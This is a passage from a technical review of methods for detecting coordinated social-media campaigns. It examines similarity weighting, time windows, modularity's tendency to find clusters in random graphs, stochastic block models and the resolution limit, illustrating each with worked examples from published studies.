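3. compares every pair of rows and links accounts whose rows are similar;
4. removes weak links;
5. looks for groups in what is left.

The usual way to reduce the weight of common items is inverse document frequency (IDF), a measure that search engines use to play down common words. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, define it as

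$$\mathrm{idf}_j=\ln\Bigl(1+\frac{N}{n_j}\Bigr)$$

where N counts all the accounts and $n_j$ only those that used item j. If account a used the item $c_{aj}$ times, its entry in the table becomes $x_{aj}=c_{aj}\,\mathrm{idf}_j$. The similarity of accounts a and b is the cosine of the angle between their rows:

$$s_{ab}=\frac{\sum_j x_{aj}x_{bj}}{\sqrt{\sum_j x_{aj}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j x_{bj}^2}}$$

It is 0 if the accounts have no item in common and 1 if they used the same items in the same proportions.

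For example, suppose that 1,000 accounts share web links. Half of them share a clip of a famous speech, and five each share an article about a bridge and an article about a bakery. The IDF of the clip is ln 3, or 1.10, and that of each article is ln 201, or 5.30. Three of the accounts shared the following:

| Account | Speech clip | Bridge article | Bakery article |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
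| B | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After weighting, A's row is (1.10, 5.30, 0) and B's is (3.30, 5.30, 0), so their similarity is (1.10 × 3.30 + 5.30 × 5.30) / (5.42 × 6.24) = 0.94. A and C, which have only the clip in common, get 0.04, and B and C get 0.11. With the raw counts, the three similarities would have been 0.89, 0.50 and 0.67, in the same order, so the weighting has almost removed the links that came from the famous clip.

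It fails, however, for accounts with very short rows. Two people who shared the clip and nothing else have a similarity of exactly 1, because the IDF appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. Analysts therefore set a minimum level of activity. Silva and colleagues require at least ten posts and ten different items for each kind of behaviour, and they ignore items that fewer than ten accounts used. These filters remove many campaign accounts before the analysis begins. In their Chinese dataset, only 124 of the 699 campaign accounts passed the filters for even one kind of behaviour. In a dataset from the United Arab Emirates, 2,822 of 3,658 did.

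Very busy accounts overlap simply because they share so much, and Silva and colleagues developed a statistical correction for this.

### How close in time

Many analysts count two actions as similar only if they occur within the same time window. Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, tested windows of seven lengths, from 10 seconds to a day, on 14 known campaigns. They linked accounts that reposted the same post within a window, weighted each link by the number of such posts, and ran Louvain on each pair of neighbouring windows.

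With the shortest windows, communities in which campaign accounts formed a majority often consisted almost entirely of campaign accounts. As the windows grew longer, Louvain increasingly grouped these accounts with ordinary users who had reposted the same content. But for some campaigns, including one in Armenia, almost no short window contained a community with a campaign majority, while for others, such as one linked to Ghana and Nigeria, more than 80% did. The high precision of the short windows somewhat overstates how well they work, because the researchers calculated it only for windows where such a community existed.

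The choice of time window changes which accounts look suspicious, and an analyst looking for an unknown campaign can't know in advance how closely together its accounts act. Weber and Neumann (2020), in *Who's in the Gang?*, searched tweets about an Australian regional election for groups that retweeted the same posts within a set window. They found 633 suspicious accounts with a 15-minute window and 815 with a one-day window, but only 100 accounts were on both lists.

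### One link and 200 strangers

If 200 people who don't know each other share the same newspaper article, this creates no links between them in an interaction graph. In a similarity graph, it links every pair of them, which gives 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 links and makes the group as dense as possible.

A campaign of 20 accounts that all share the same 50 links would form 190 pairs. If the analyst counts shared links, each pair has a weight of 50, for a total of 9,500. The strangers have a total of 19,900, more than twice as much. If the graph contained only these two groups, its Q would be 0.44. A graph of ten articles, each with its own 200 readers and no campaign, would score 0.9, the highest score possible for ten groups.

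Such links can accumulate quickly. Weber and Neumann linked accounts that used the same hashtag within 15 minutes and got 1,281,134 links among 13,831 accounts, an average of about 185 partners per account. The number is high partly because they collected the tweets by searching for nine hashtags and the names of 134 political accounts. Many people were therefore in the data because they had used one of the same few hashtags.

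*Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem with a rule Newman devised for co-authors of scientific papers. If n accounts used an item, it adds only 1/(n − 1) to the weight between any two of them. Each pair of strangers now has a weight of 1/199, and the strangers' total weight falls from 19,900 to 100. In the campaign, each shared link adds 1/19 to every pair, for a total of 500. The campaign therefore has five times the strangers' weight instead of half.

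The strangers still form a group. The rule reduces the weight of all 19,900 links by the same factor but removes none, and splitting a set of accounts that are all equally linked to each other and to nobody else never increases modularity. An analyst who looks only at the list of groups will see the strangers alongside the campaign. Requiring ten different shared items, as Silva and colleagues do, would remove readers who shared only that article, but not readers who share ten popular articles a week.

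### Cutting weak links or keeping a scale

Even after weighting, a similarity graph usually has far too many links, and the rule for removing them largely determines which accounts look coordinated. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) gives an example, using a graph that links accounts by the apps they post from. The researchers ignored apps with more than 500 users, then tested how changing this limit affected the list of the most similar 0.1% of users. They measured the overlap between the old and new lists as the number of users on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap was 0.75 with a limit of 300 and 0.63 with a limit of 1,000. Changing any other setting left it at 0.91 or more.

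Pacheco and colleagues either kept a fixed share of the heaviest links or chose behaviour so odd that every link was suspicious. They tried five kinds of behaviour on Twitter:

| Two accounts were linked if they | Setting | Links kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| had used the same username | Log of a bot-checking service | All | 7,879 linked accounts; the largest group had 722 |
| posted the same or similar images | Hong Kong protests, 2,945 accounts | Heaviest 1% | 315 accounts in three clusters, one for the protests and two against |
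| posted the same sequence of hashtags in a day | US midterm elections of 2018 | All | 1,809 accounts in 617 daily cases of coordination |
| retweeted the same tweets | Debate over the White Helmets, a volunteer group in Syria, 11,669 accounts | Heaviest 0.5% | Separate groups for and against the volunteers |
| posted in the same half-hours | Cryptocurrencies, 887,239 accounts | Heaviest 0.5% | Clusters promoting coins, along with advertising and spam |

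They then treated each connected component as a coordinated group. A connected component is a set of accounts that are all linked to one another, either directly or through other accounts. This is sensible if every remaining link is suspicious, but a single mistaken link can join two unrelated groups.

The results are suggestive, but the researchers judged the accounts by manual inspection, without labels from an outside party. In the three cases where they could check accounts with a bot detector, coordinated accounts were more likely than others to look automated, but in two of those cases most of them looked human. The largest group with identical hashtags on one October day had 404 accounts, all of which had posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at President Trump when somebody died from gun violence. The accounts shared a source, but their owners may well have signed up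 willingly. Pacheco and colleagues point out that news websites can cause the same kind of match, because everyone who presses a share button posts an identical message.

In *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues argue against a fixed cut-off between coordinated and uncoordinated accounts. From 11 million election tweets, they took the top 1% of users by number of retweets (10,782 accounts) and measured how similar their retweets were, using IDF weighting and cosine similarity. When they tried a cut-off of 0.9, a value from earlier work by Pacheco's group, only six links remained.

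They used a "backbone" filter instead, which compares each link with the other links of the same account. Suppose an account has 11 links and one of them carries 40% of its strength. If the account's strength were divided among its links at random, the chance of a given link getting at least 40% would be only (1 − 0.4)¹⁰, or about 0.006, so the filter keeps it. A light link can therefore survive if it carries a large share of a quiet account's strength. The filter left 276,775 links.

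The researchers then ran Louvain on the filtered graph to find communities, removed the weakest links and any accounts left without links, and ran Louvain again, starting from the previous groups. They repeated this until no links remained. An account's degree of coordination depends on how long it stays in the graph, so a score of 0.9 means that it is still there when only the heaviest 10% of links remain.

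The seven communities included Conservative, Labour and Scottish National Party supporters and people campaigning for tactical voting. Many Labour and Conservative accounts dropped out early, while most members of a small group protesting against the loan charge, a tax, remained until about 0.9. The strongest coordination was in small groups of activists and political antagonists, with no sign that a hidden operator was directing them.

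The scale avoids a single arbitrary cut-off and shows differences between groups that the cut-off would hide. But it is relative to the data. Any graph has a heaviest 10% of links, even if no accounts in it are coordinating, and the same is true of the heaviest 0.5% that Pacheco and colleagues kept. An analyst who wants to report or remove accounts still has to choose a cut-off on the scale.

### Several kinds of action at once

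Both studies looked at one kind of behaviour at a time, but a campaign may use hashtags one day and retweets the next. The simplest way to cover every behaviour is to add up all the weights in a single graph, which is called flattening. Weber and Neumann allowed for this but warned that the weights are not comparable. In their election data, sharing a hashtag produced about 16 times as many links as sharing a retweet, so hashtags would dominate a combined graph.

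A multi-layer, or multiplex, graph keeps a separate layer of links for each kind of action, and the search for groups covers all the layers at once. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with flattening the layers into one graph, using two Twitter datasets. Flattening could lose a substantial part of the structure, while the multi-layer graph preserved nearly all the communities found in the single layers and revealed others. The additional communities are not necessarily campaigns, however, and only one of the datasets had labels to check against.

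The method of Iannucci and colleagues also replaces fixed time windows with gradual decay. In the layer for one kind of action, the weight between accounts u and v is

$$w_{uv}=\sum_{k}\sum_{\Delta t}\frac{e^{-\beta\,\Delta t}}{n_k-1}$$

where k runs over the items that both accounts used, $n_k$ is the number of accounts that used item k, and Δt is the time between one account's use of the item and the other's next use of it. The rate β determines how quickly the evidence fades, and it can differ between layers. Suppose that 11 accounts used a hashtag and that β halves the evidence every ten minutes. Two accounts that used it at the same moment gain a weight of 0.1, and two that used it 20 minutes apart gain 0.025.

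To find groups, the researchers run the Leiden algorithm on a version of weighted modularity that covers all the layers. They choose β by trying different values and keeping the one that gives each layer the highest modularity. This method needs no labelled campaigns, but a high score is not independent evidence of groups, because the researchers tuned the graph to score highly.

In tests on 26 labelled datasets against a range of alternatives, the method with four layers had the best average rank, 3.12, on a measure of precision that ignores groups of one. The researchers designed that measure themselves. A method that links accounts by synchronized mentions ranked 3.38 on it, but did better when averaged over all six of their measures, with a rank of 4.74 against 5.10. The multi-layer method's practical advantage is that an analyst doesn't have to guess which behaviour a campaign will use.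 A simple count of shared retweets, for example, missed the Iranian campaigns.

### Similar videos on TikTok

The usual graphs don't work well on TikTok because it has few reposts and little text. Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, studied 1.35 million videos that 362,000 users posted about the 2024 US presidential election. They built separate similarity graphs for seven kinds of behaviour, including hashtag sequences, posting times, linked websites, spoken words and the videos themselves. For speech, they linked two accounts only if both had posted matching words in the same second at least twice.

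They used eigenvector centrality, not modularity. An account's centrality is high if it has heavy links to others whose centrality is also high. In the hashtag graph, they kept the top 2% of accounts. For August 2024, this left 68 accounts, each linked to all the others with the maximum weight of 1. That pattern alone is weak evidence of coordination, because 68 strangers who copied their hashtags from the same popular video would produce it too.

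The other evidence is much stronger. All 68 usernames began with the same presidential candidate's name, the videos carried the same watermark, and the accounts posted one after another, less than five minutes apart. Over a third of the videos had AI-generated voices. A synthetic voice does not show that a language model wrote the script, though, so the accounts may have been automated without being AI-driven.

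A second network, which promoted another candidate, appeared in the graphs for websites, posting times, speech and video. Each graph showed mostly different accounts, so a single graph would have missed much of the network.

Other kinds of behaviour produced no convincing evidence of coordination. A graph linking accounts that made video replies to the same users contained a cluster of very active people who were arguing with their opponents. Their posts were not synchronized or repetitive, and the researchers judged them to be ordinary partisans. Graphs based on duets and stitches, which combine a user's video with somebody else's, contained no suspicious clusters either.

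### Where modularity comes in

In these studies, modularity mostly enters after the researchers have built the graph, and some of them hardly use it:

| Study | Use of modularity | Other ways of finding groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pacheco and colleagues | Louvain once, to split the group of 722 accounts that shared usernames | Connected components |
| Nizzoli and colleagues | Louvain, repeated as weak links are removed | None |
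| Weber and Neumann | Louvain as a first step | Small groups built up from the heaviest links |
| Panayiotou and colleagues | Louvain on neighbouring time windows | None |
| Iannucci and colleagues | Choice of the decay rate, then Leiden across layers | None |
| Luceri and colleagues | None | Dense groups left after pruning by centrality |

Weber and Neumann also compared grouping methods on the same graph. Their own method takes each Louvain community, starts with its heaviest link and adds the next heaviest adjoining link until the average weight falls too far. Applied to accounts that retweeted the same posts within 15 minutes, it returned 633 accounts in 167 groups. A method based on each account's nearest neighbours returned a single group of 1,041 accounts, and a simple cut-off by weight returned 85 accounts in 31 groups. The first two methods had only 56 accounts in common. Of the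 85 accounts found by the cut-off, 36 were also found by Weber and Neumann's method and 44 by the nearest-neighbour method.

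## Clusters that modularity finds in pure chance

A group of accounts can be densely linked by chance. Premise C requires the analyst to rule this out. High modularity is not enough to do so, because the best partition of a graph often scores well even when its links are random.

### Why zero is the wrong baseline

Modularity subtracts the weight that chance would put inside the groups, but a score well above zero indicates more than chance only if somebody chose the groups before seeing the links. Suppose an analyst sorts 1,000 accounts into ten groups by the last digit of their ID numbers, and links between the accounts then form at random. The groups will contain about as much weight as the formula predicts, so Q will be close to zero. Louvain and Leiden instead start from the finished graph and search for groups with as much excess weight as possible. Every random graph has places where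 links happen to bunch together, and the algorithms draw their groups around them.

Peixoto (2021), in *Descriptive vs. inferential community detection in networks*, compares maximizing modularity to data dredging, in which a researcher tests many patterns on the same data and reports only the striking ones. The formula for modularity, Q, does not correct for the number of partitions the algorithm could have chosen.

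The number of possible partitions is enormous. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) gives an example with 200 nodes, where each pair has a 2% chance of a link, which makes about 400 links. Splitting the nodes at random into seven equal groups puts about 8 links inside each group. But there are more than 10¹⁵⁰ such splits, and typically one of them has about 36 links inside each group. That puts 252 of the 400 links, or 63%, inside groups, against the 14% expected by chance, so Q is about 0.49. Newman's rule of thumb would count this as a good division. Guimerà and colleagues found that a random graph can score as high as one with groups built in.

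Comparing the result with random partitions of the same graph is a poor safeguard against this. McDiarmid and Skerman warn that the comparison is "likely to give a false positive". If an analyst assigns every account to one of k groups uniformly at random, two linked accounts land in the same group with probability 1/k, so on average a share 1/k of the links falls inside groups. The formula subtracts the share expected by chance, which is never below 1/k. Random partitions therefore have an average modularity slightly below zero on every graph, and almost any optimised partition will score higher.

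### Sparse graphs score high

The highest modularity a random graph can reach depends mainly on its mean degree, the average number of links per account. McDiarmid and Skerman, surveying the mathematics, report that for a large random graph with mean degree c above 1, this maximum almost certainly lies between 0.668/√c and 3.06/√c. Physicists had predicted about 0.97/√c. Guimerà and colleagues had estimated a somewhat faster decline as c grows, which *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2019) refuted.

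| Mean degree of the random graph | Proven minimum for the highest Q | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 25 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

A modularity score of 0.3 means very little if accounts have ten or fewer links each. If they have one or fewer, the score of a large random graph approaches 1, because the graph breaks into many small pieces, each of which becomes a group.

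A graph in which every account has exactly three partners, chosen at random, shows where such scores come from. If the graph is large, it almost always contains a closed loop that visits every account once. The loop uses two of each account's three links, so it contains two thirds of all links. Cutting the loop into 100 equal stretches and treating each as a community keeps nearly all of the loop's links inside communities. The share of links expected inside communities by chance is only 1/100, so Q is about 0.66. The members of a community have nothing in common except being near each other on an arbitrary loop.

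Peixoto ran modularity maximisation on 5,000 simulated graphs of 1,000 nodes, in which every node had five random links. Random partitions into 15 groups scored close to zero, while the partitions that maximised Q scored far higher. In the graph he shows in detail, the best partition had 15 groups that look like clear communities, although he had built none into the graph. He then took 263 real networks from many fields and randomised each one while keeping every node's number of links. Modularity maximisation found groups in the randomised versions too, and their number was strongly correlated with the number in the originals. Finding, say, 40 communities in a network this way is therefore weak evidence that the network has any.

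Graphs of social media accounts are often this sparse. In *Separating Polarization from Noise*, Salloum, Chen and Kivelä (2021) studied 203 Twitter networks, mostly built from retweets about the 2019 Finnish election. The networks had, on average, about 4,000 accounts and a mean degree of 3. A random graph of that density should have a modularity of about 0.56.

Incomplete data make the problem worse. If 1,000 accounts all interact equally with one another, their graph has no groups, and its highest modularity is exactly 0. If a researcher can collect only a random 0.4% of the links, each account has about four left, and the highest modularity rises to about 0.49. McDiarmid and Skerman report that the highest modularity of a random sample of links is close to that of the full graph once the sample's mean degree is high enough. Filters that keep only the heaviest 1% of links also thin a graph,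 but not at random, so the figures in the table are only a warning for those graphs.

### Fifty popular posts

Suppose that 50 people each write one post, that 100 strangers repost each of them, and that nobody reposts more than one. The interaction graph consists of 50 stars, with an author at the centre of each and no links between them. Every star has 1/50 of the weight and 1/50 of the strength, so

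$$Q = 50\left(\frac{1}{50}-\frac{1}{50^2}\right) = 1-\frac{1}{50} = 0.98$$

This is the highest score possible for 50 groups, even though no accounts coordinated. The number of reposts makes no difference as long as each post gets an equal share. If one post attracts half of all the reposts and the other 49 share the rest equally, Q is still 0.74.

Each "community" here is the audience of one post. The score is high because every account appears in the data only once, which is common when a researcher collects posts for a few days or on one topic. Peixoto gives a similar example, in which 13 nodes have 20 links each and 230 nodes have one. He connected the nodes at random, keeping each node's number of links fixed. The resulting graph divides into 13 groups, with only 13 of the 245 links running between them. When he connected the same nodes at random again, he got 13 unrelated groups. An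 occasional reposter in such a graph belongs to a group only because of one repost, which could easily have gone to somebody else.

### Accounts that change groups between runs

Aref and colleagues' small graphs showed that partitions with nearly equal scores can differ substantially. Researchers call this degeneracy, and it is common in graphs that do contain real groups. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) explain it in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* using a graph of k groups that have about equal strength and few links between them. Merging two of the groups lowers Q by at most 2/k², or 0.005 with 20 groups.

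There are also many ways to merge them. If the 20 groups form a chain, each of the 19 neighbouring pairs can be merged or kept separate, which gives 2¹⁹ partitions, or about 524,000. Other arrangements give even more. The best partition is therefore harder to identify when a network has more distinct groups. Good and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in most weighted networks, because the weights reduce the penalty for some mergers. *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks* (2011) reports many near-ties in weighted networks of brain regions and very few in their randomised versions, so unstable groups don't prove that a network is random.

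The disagreements extend to large groups. Good and colleagues sampled high-scoring partitions of a bacterium's metabolic network of 482 molecules, then kept the nine largest groups of each partition and lumped the rest together. This removed only 0.05% of the disagreement, so little of it came from the small groups. Small errors in the data can also change the best partition. McDiarmid and Skerman note that deleting a single link changes the highest score by less than 2/m but can decide whether the best partition merges or separates two groups.

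For example, suppose that twelve campaign accounts exchange a few replies with a fan club of 200 people. Leiden merges the two groups in one run and separates them in the next, with modularity scores that differ only in the fourth decimal place. The fans' behavior is the same in both runs, so an analyst who publishes the list from a single run may be accusing 200 people because of the order in which the algorithm visited the accounts.

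Counting the runs in which an account is grouped with the campaign is more informative. But if a fan is grouped with it in 40 runs out of 100, that does not mean he has a 40% chance of belonging to it. The figure describes how the algorithm resolves near-ties, regardless of whether the fan is part of the campaign.

### Describing a network and explaining it

Peixoto divides community detection methods into two kinds. Descriptive methods find patterns in a network without explaining how they arose. Inferential methods explicitly model how groups could have produced the links, then find the groups that best explain the observed links. He illustrates the difference with the famous photograph of a "face" on Mars. Anyone can point to the eyes and mouth, but the explanation of the picture is a mountain and some shadows. Modularity maximisation is descriptive, but people often use it as if it were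 inferential.

To tell which kind a task needs, he suggests asking whether the conclusions would be less useful if the network turned out to be random. Randomness would not matter to an engineer dividing a computer chip into modules, since the division still saves wiring, and it would matter little to a platform trying to slow a rumour by limiting the spread between groups. But it would matter a great deal to an analyst looking for a campaign, because the claim that one operator directed these accounts is a claim about how the links arose.

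Descriptive methods also make assumptions, but leave them implicit. Peixoto shows that maximising modularity amounts to fitting a model in which all groups have the same total strength and all partitions are equally likely before seeing the data. Most possible partitions have very many groups, about 720 for 1,000 nodes, so the method starts out biased towards finding many groups.

### Running the search on randomised copies

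The most common remedy is to find out what the same search achieves on comparable random graphs:

1. Rejoin the links at random, as in the derivation of the formula for Q, so that each account keeps its number of links.
2. Run the same algorithm on this randomised copy and record its highest score.
3. Repeat this many times, and compare the real score with the scores of the copies.

The second step is essential because if the analyst only scored the original groups on the copies, the result would be near zero, and the comparison would again not account for the search.

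Salloum and colleagues tested how much this improves eight scores, including modularity, that researchers use to measure how far a network splits into two camps. All eight were high for random networks. One of them measures how likely a random reader is to stay within one camp. It was 0.57 for tweets about a British election debate, but randomised copies of that network averaged 0.27. For a Finnish hashtag about trans rights, the real network scored 0.68 and its copies 0.74, so the apparent division was no greater than chance would produce. Subtracting the copies' score made the measures 38% to 220% better at telling which of 203 networks people had labelled as polarised. Most of the corrected scores did better than the best uncorrected one.

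However, the test applies to the whole graph, so a significant result does not show that any particular group is real. Peixoto demonstrates this with a random graph in which he added links to make six nodes a clique. Its highest modularity was significantly above that of comparable random graphs (P = 0.002), which is correct because six nodes would hardly ever form a clique by chance. But the partition with the highest modularity contained seven meaningless groups besides one that roughly matched the clique. Most political networks contain at least one real division, such as that between two parties, so they will pass the test easily, and an analyst would be wrong to conclude from this that every group in the partition is significant.

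The result also depends on what the copies preserve. In the example of the 50 stars, half of the loose ends belong to reposters. If the analyst ignores the direction of the links, about a quarter of the links in each copy will join two reposters, and another quarter will join two authors. The copies then score about 0.75, so the real graph, at 0.98, passes the test although nobody coordinated. If the analyst requires every link to run from a reposter to an author, each copy again consists of 50 stars and scores 0.98, the same as the real graph.

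Building a better null model into the formula for Q does not remove the need for such a test. Peixoto points out that a maximised score will find groups in random graphs drawn from the new null model as well. (Null models of how accounts behave, as opposed to how links fall, are the subject of a later section.)

### Consensus over runs, and fresh data

Another remedy is to run the algorithm many times and keep only the groups that recur. This method, called consensus clustering, reduces the effect of the visiting order but does not protect against chance patterns in the data. Peixoto combined 100,000 high-scoring partitions of one small random network and found substantial agreement among them, because the network's links had bunched together by chance and every run used the same links.

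An analyst gets better protection by taking the groups found in one week's replies and calculating Q for them on the next week's replies, without searching again. Because the groups were fixed in advance, zero is the right baseline, and groups that came from chance should score close to it. A group that keeps its excess weight has some real cause, though this may well be friendship or a shared football club. The check can also miss a real campaign if the operator has replaced the accounts in the meantime.

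### Stochastic block models

The main inferential alternative to modularity is the stochastic block model, which generates random graphs. It assigns every node to a group, sets the number of links within each group and between each pair of groups, and then places links at random to match those numbers. A "degree-corrected" version also sets each node's number of links, so that it does not group accounts together merely because they are popular.

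To find groups, the analyst runs the recipe backwards. Of all partitions b, the method prefers the one most likely to lie behind the observed graph A. This is the same as preferring the partition that allows the shortest description of the graph, measured in bits:

$$\Sigma = -\log_2 P(A\mid b)-\log_2 P(b)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the links once the groups are known, and the second is the number needed to describe the groups. With more groups, the links take fewer bits to describe but the groups take more, so the method adds a group only if doing so reduces the total.

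A simplified calculation shows how strict this is. Take 1,000 accounts with 2,500 links. Naming a group of twelve takes about 91 bits, because there are about 2 × 10²⁷ possible sets of twelve. In a graph this sparse, describing a single link takes about 7.6 bits. If all 66 pairs among the twelve are linked, listing those links one by one would take 504 bits, so naming the group instead saves about 400. If only 20 of the pairs are linked, treating the twelve as a group saves about 92 bits, barely more than the 91 needed to name it. Twelve accounts picked in advance would have a third of a link between them on average, so 20 links is sixty times what chance predicts. It is still borderline evidence when somebody has searched through every possible set of twelve to find it, and modularity makes no correction for that search.

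In Peixoto's graph with the planted clique, a block model found the clique and put all the other nodes in a single group. Vazquez (2025), in *Emergence of network communities driven by local rules*, compared the methods on 1,000 simulated networks per setting. Modularity maximisation found at least two groups in every network of ten nodes or more, and in every randomised copy. The degree-corrected block model found essentially none in the randomised copies of networks grown by local rules.

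Modularity also seems to find spurious groups in real networks. *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and Clauset, 2018) applied 16 methods to 572 of them. Standard modularity maximisation was among the methods that found two to three times as many groups as the rest. Its groups were also poor at predicting links that had been hidden from the method, which is a sign of overfitting, or mistaking accidents of the data for structure. Block models that minimise the description length were the best general choice, but no method was best on every network. The comparison ignored weights and directions, so it does not show which method is best for weighted graphs of accounts.

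Block models also have limits of their own:

- **They can find groups among identical members.** In one of Vazquez's simulations, each new node linked to a random existing node and to one of that node's neighbours. All the nodes were of the same kind. Yet the block model found two or more groups in almost every network of over 100 nodes, and an average of about 197 groups in networks of 100,000. People often find new accounts to follow through those they already follow, so groups like these may form on social media without any shared identity, let alone an operator.
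- **They can miss real groups.** When the evidence is thin, the method errs towards too few groups. This protects innocent people but may hide a small or loosely linked campaign.
- **They are slower.** Peixoto, who develops software for block models, found that their running time grows with the size of the network at the same rate as Leiden's but is longer by a roughly constant factor. He puts the practical limit at about 10 million links on a laptop and a billion or more on large computers.

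### What modularity is still good for

Peixoto concludes that using modularity to draw inferences is a "red flag", and that analysts should replace it even when they want only ordinary dense groups, since a simple block model finds those at comparable speed. This is persuasive for graphs as sparse as the Twitter networks above, but less so for dense graphs. McDiarmid and Skerman describe results for graphs with a fixed number of equal groups built in. As the mean degree grows, the partition with the highest modularity comes to match the true groups for all but a vanishing share of the nodes. Peixoto replies that almost any method succeeds in such easy cases and that real networks are rarely so dense. Similarity graphs, such as Weber and Neumann's hashtag graph, can be an exception. In such a graph, clusters that arise by chance are a smaller worry than dense groups of ordinary people who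 used the same hashtag.

Modularity is also useful as a first description because it is fast and widely available. An investigator facing a million accounts can use a Louvain partition to decide where to look first. If a person then checks each group against evidence not used to build the graph, such as profile details or the text of the posts, a spurious group wastes some time but harms nobody. The partition is not a sound basis for removing accounts or naming them in public.

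## Small campaigns merged into large communities

Premise B is that the method returns a campaign as one group. The method can fail to do this even when the campaign's accounts interact mostly with each other, because whether a small group stays separate depends on the amount of activity in the rest of the graph.

### When two groups score higher as one

Take two groups with total strengths $K_1$ and $K_2$, and let $E$ be the weight between them. Merging them brings $E$ inside a group, which adds $E/m$ to the modularity. It also raises the degree tax, because the square of $K_1+K_2$ exceeds the sum of the two separate squares by $2K_1K_2$. The net change is

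$$\Delta Q=\frac{E}{m}-\frac{K_1K_2}{2m^2}$$

so the merged group scores higher whenever

$$E>\frac{K_1K_2}{2m}$$

The right-hand side is the weight expected by chance between the two groups. For the two triangles in the earlier example, it is 32 × 8/40 = 6.4. The actual weight between them is only 2, so they stay separate.

In a large graph, the expected weight between two small groups can be far below 1, in which case a single link is enough to merge them. Fortunato and Barthélemy illustrate this in *Resolution limit in community detection* with a ring of cliques. Each clique has five nodes and ten links, and one link joins it to each neighboring clique, so its strength is 22. The middle row below is their example, and the other two apply the same formula to shorter and longer rings.

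| Cliques in the ring | Total links | Links expected between neighbours | Q with cliques separate | Q with cliques in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 220 | 1.10 | 0.859 | 0.855 |
| 30 | 330 | 0.73 | 0.876 | 0.888 |
| 1,000 | 11,000 | 0.02 | 0.908 | 0.953 |

The rows differ only in the number of cliques in the ring. With more than 22, the highest-scoring partition no longer keeps the cliques separate, even though the cliques and the links between them are unchanged.

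More generally, suppose that two groups each contain $l$ links, share one link and have one link each to the rest of the graph. Each group has strength $2l+2$, so they merge if $(2l+2)^2<2m$, or roughly if $l$ is below $\sqrt{m/2}$, which is called the resolution limit. *Tolerating the Community Detection Resolution Limit with Edge Weighting* (Berry, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2009) extended the limit to weighted graphs, where it is about $\sqrt{m\varepsilon/2}$ and $\varepsilon$ is the weight of the link between the groups. In a graph of 50 million replies, the limit for two groups connected by one reply is 5,000. A hundred accounts in which every pair has exchanged one reply have a total internal weight of only 4,950, so a single reply between two such groups could merge them.

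Fortunato (2007), in *Quality functions in community detection*, traces the problem to the null model, in which any node can link to any other. Real users interact with only a limited circle, so on a big platform even a few links between two small groups can exceed what the null model expects, which favors merging them. He also points out that two cliques detected as separate may be merged once their network becomes part of a larger one. Similarly, a campaign could appear as its own group in a graph of one country's accounts but be merged into a larger community in a worldwide graph.

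### A campaign of 50 accounts

The two groups can differ greatly in size. Suppose that a graph has a total weight of 50 million, and that a campaign of 50 accounts with a strength of 5,000 targets a community of 10,000 people with a strength of 2 million. The weight expected between them by chance is 5,000 × 2,000,000/100,000,000 = 100, which is 2% of the campaign's strength. The campaign therefore merges into the community once it directs more than 2% of its activity there.

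Dividing both sides of the merging condition by $K_1$ gives

$$\frac{E}{K_1}>\frac{K_2}{2m}$$

The left side is the share of the campaign's activity that goes to the community, and the right side is the community's share of the graph's total strength. The campaign's size cancels out, so adding accounts that behave like the existing ones does not make the campaign easier to find. A campaign is harder to find when it targets a smaller community. If the community had a strength of 20,000, two replies out of 5,000 would be enough to merge the campaign into it.

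A campaign that wants readers will often exceed the 2% threshold. In *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021), Weber and Neumann examined groups of troll accounts implicated in attempts to influence a US election. Almost all of the largest group's retweets and mentions went to accounts outside the group. These did not all go to one community, but even a small part of them could exceed the threshold.

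Suppose the campaign of 50 accounts has a total edge weight of 5,000, with 500 going to the community and the other 90% staying inside the campaign. On their own, these accounts look like a close group, yet merging them with the community raises Q by 0.000008. Because the difference is so small, some runs may leave them separate, but an analyst who keeps only the highest-scoring partition is more likely to miss the campaign.

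If the analyst flags the merged group, about 10,000 people become false positives, and the precision is 50/10,050, or 0.5%. These are the people the campaign was trying to influence. If the analyst does not flag the group, the campaign goes undetected. This is the more likely error, because the campaign contributes only 0.25% of the group's strength, so its synchronized timing or repeated wording would hardly affect the group's averages.

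*A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* treats the resolution limit as a reason to use modularity cautiously, not to abandon it. That is fair for mapping a platform's main communities, but less reassuring for finding a campaign, because small groups are the most likely to be merged. Fortunato and Barthélemy suggest checking any group that contains fewer than about $\sqrt{2m}$ links, because it may combine several smaller ones. They estimated that over 95% of the 1,684 communities that other researchers had found in a network of Amazon products were below that size. Larger groups can also be mixtures if their parts have many links to each other.

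### Large communities split

*Bad Communities with High Modularity* (Kehagias and Pitsoulis, 2012) explains that maximising modularity tends to split large communities as well as merge small ones, because the degree tax favours groups of equal strength. The paper proves that some graphs with obvious groups have another partition with higher modularity that looks almost nothing like those groups.

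Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, worked out when modularity maximization splits a community whose members link to each other at random. If each member has 20 links, the best cut into halves breaks only about a third of the links, because links bunch by chance (which also produces the spurious groups in random graphs). Their formula implies that ordinary modularity splits such a community once it holds about two thirds of all the links in the graph, or about half if each member has ten links. Posts collected around one party's conference could easily contain a community that large. An analyst who saw only a fragment of it might mistake ordinary party supporters for a campaign.

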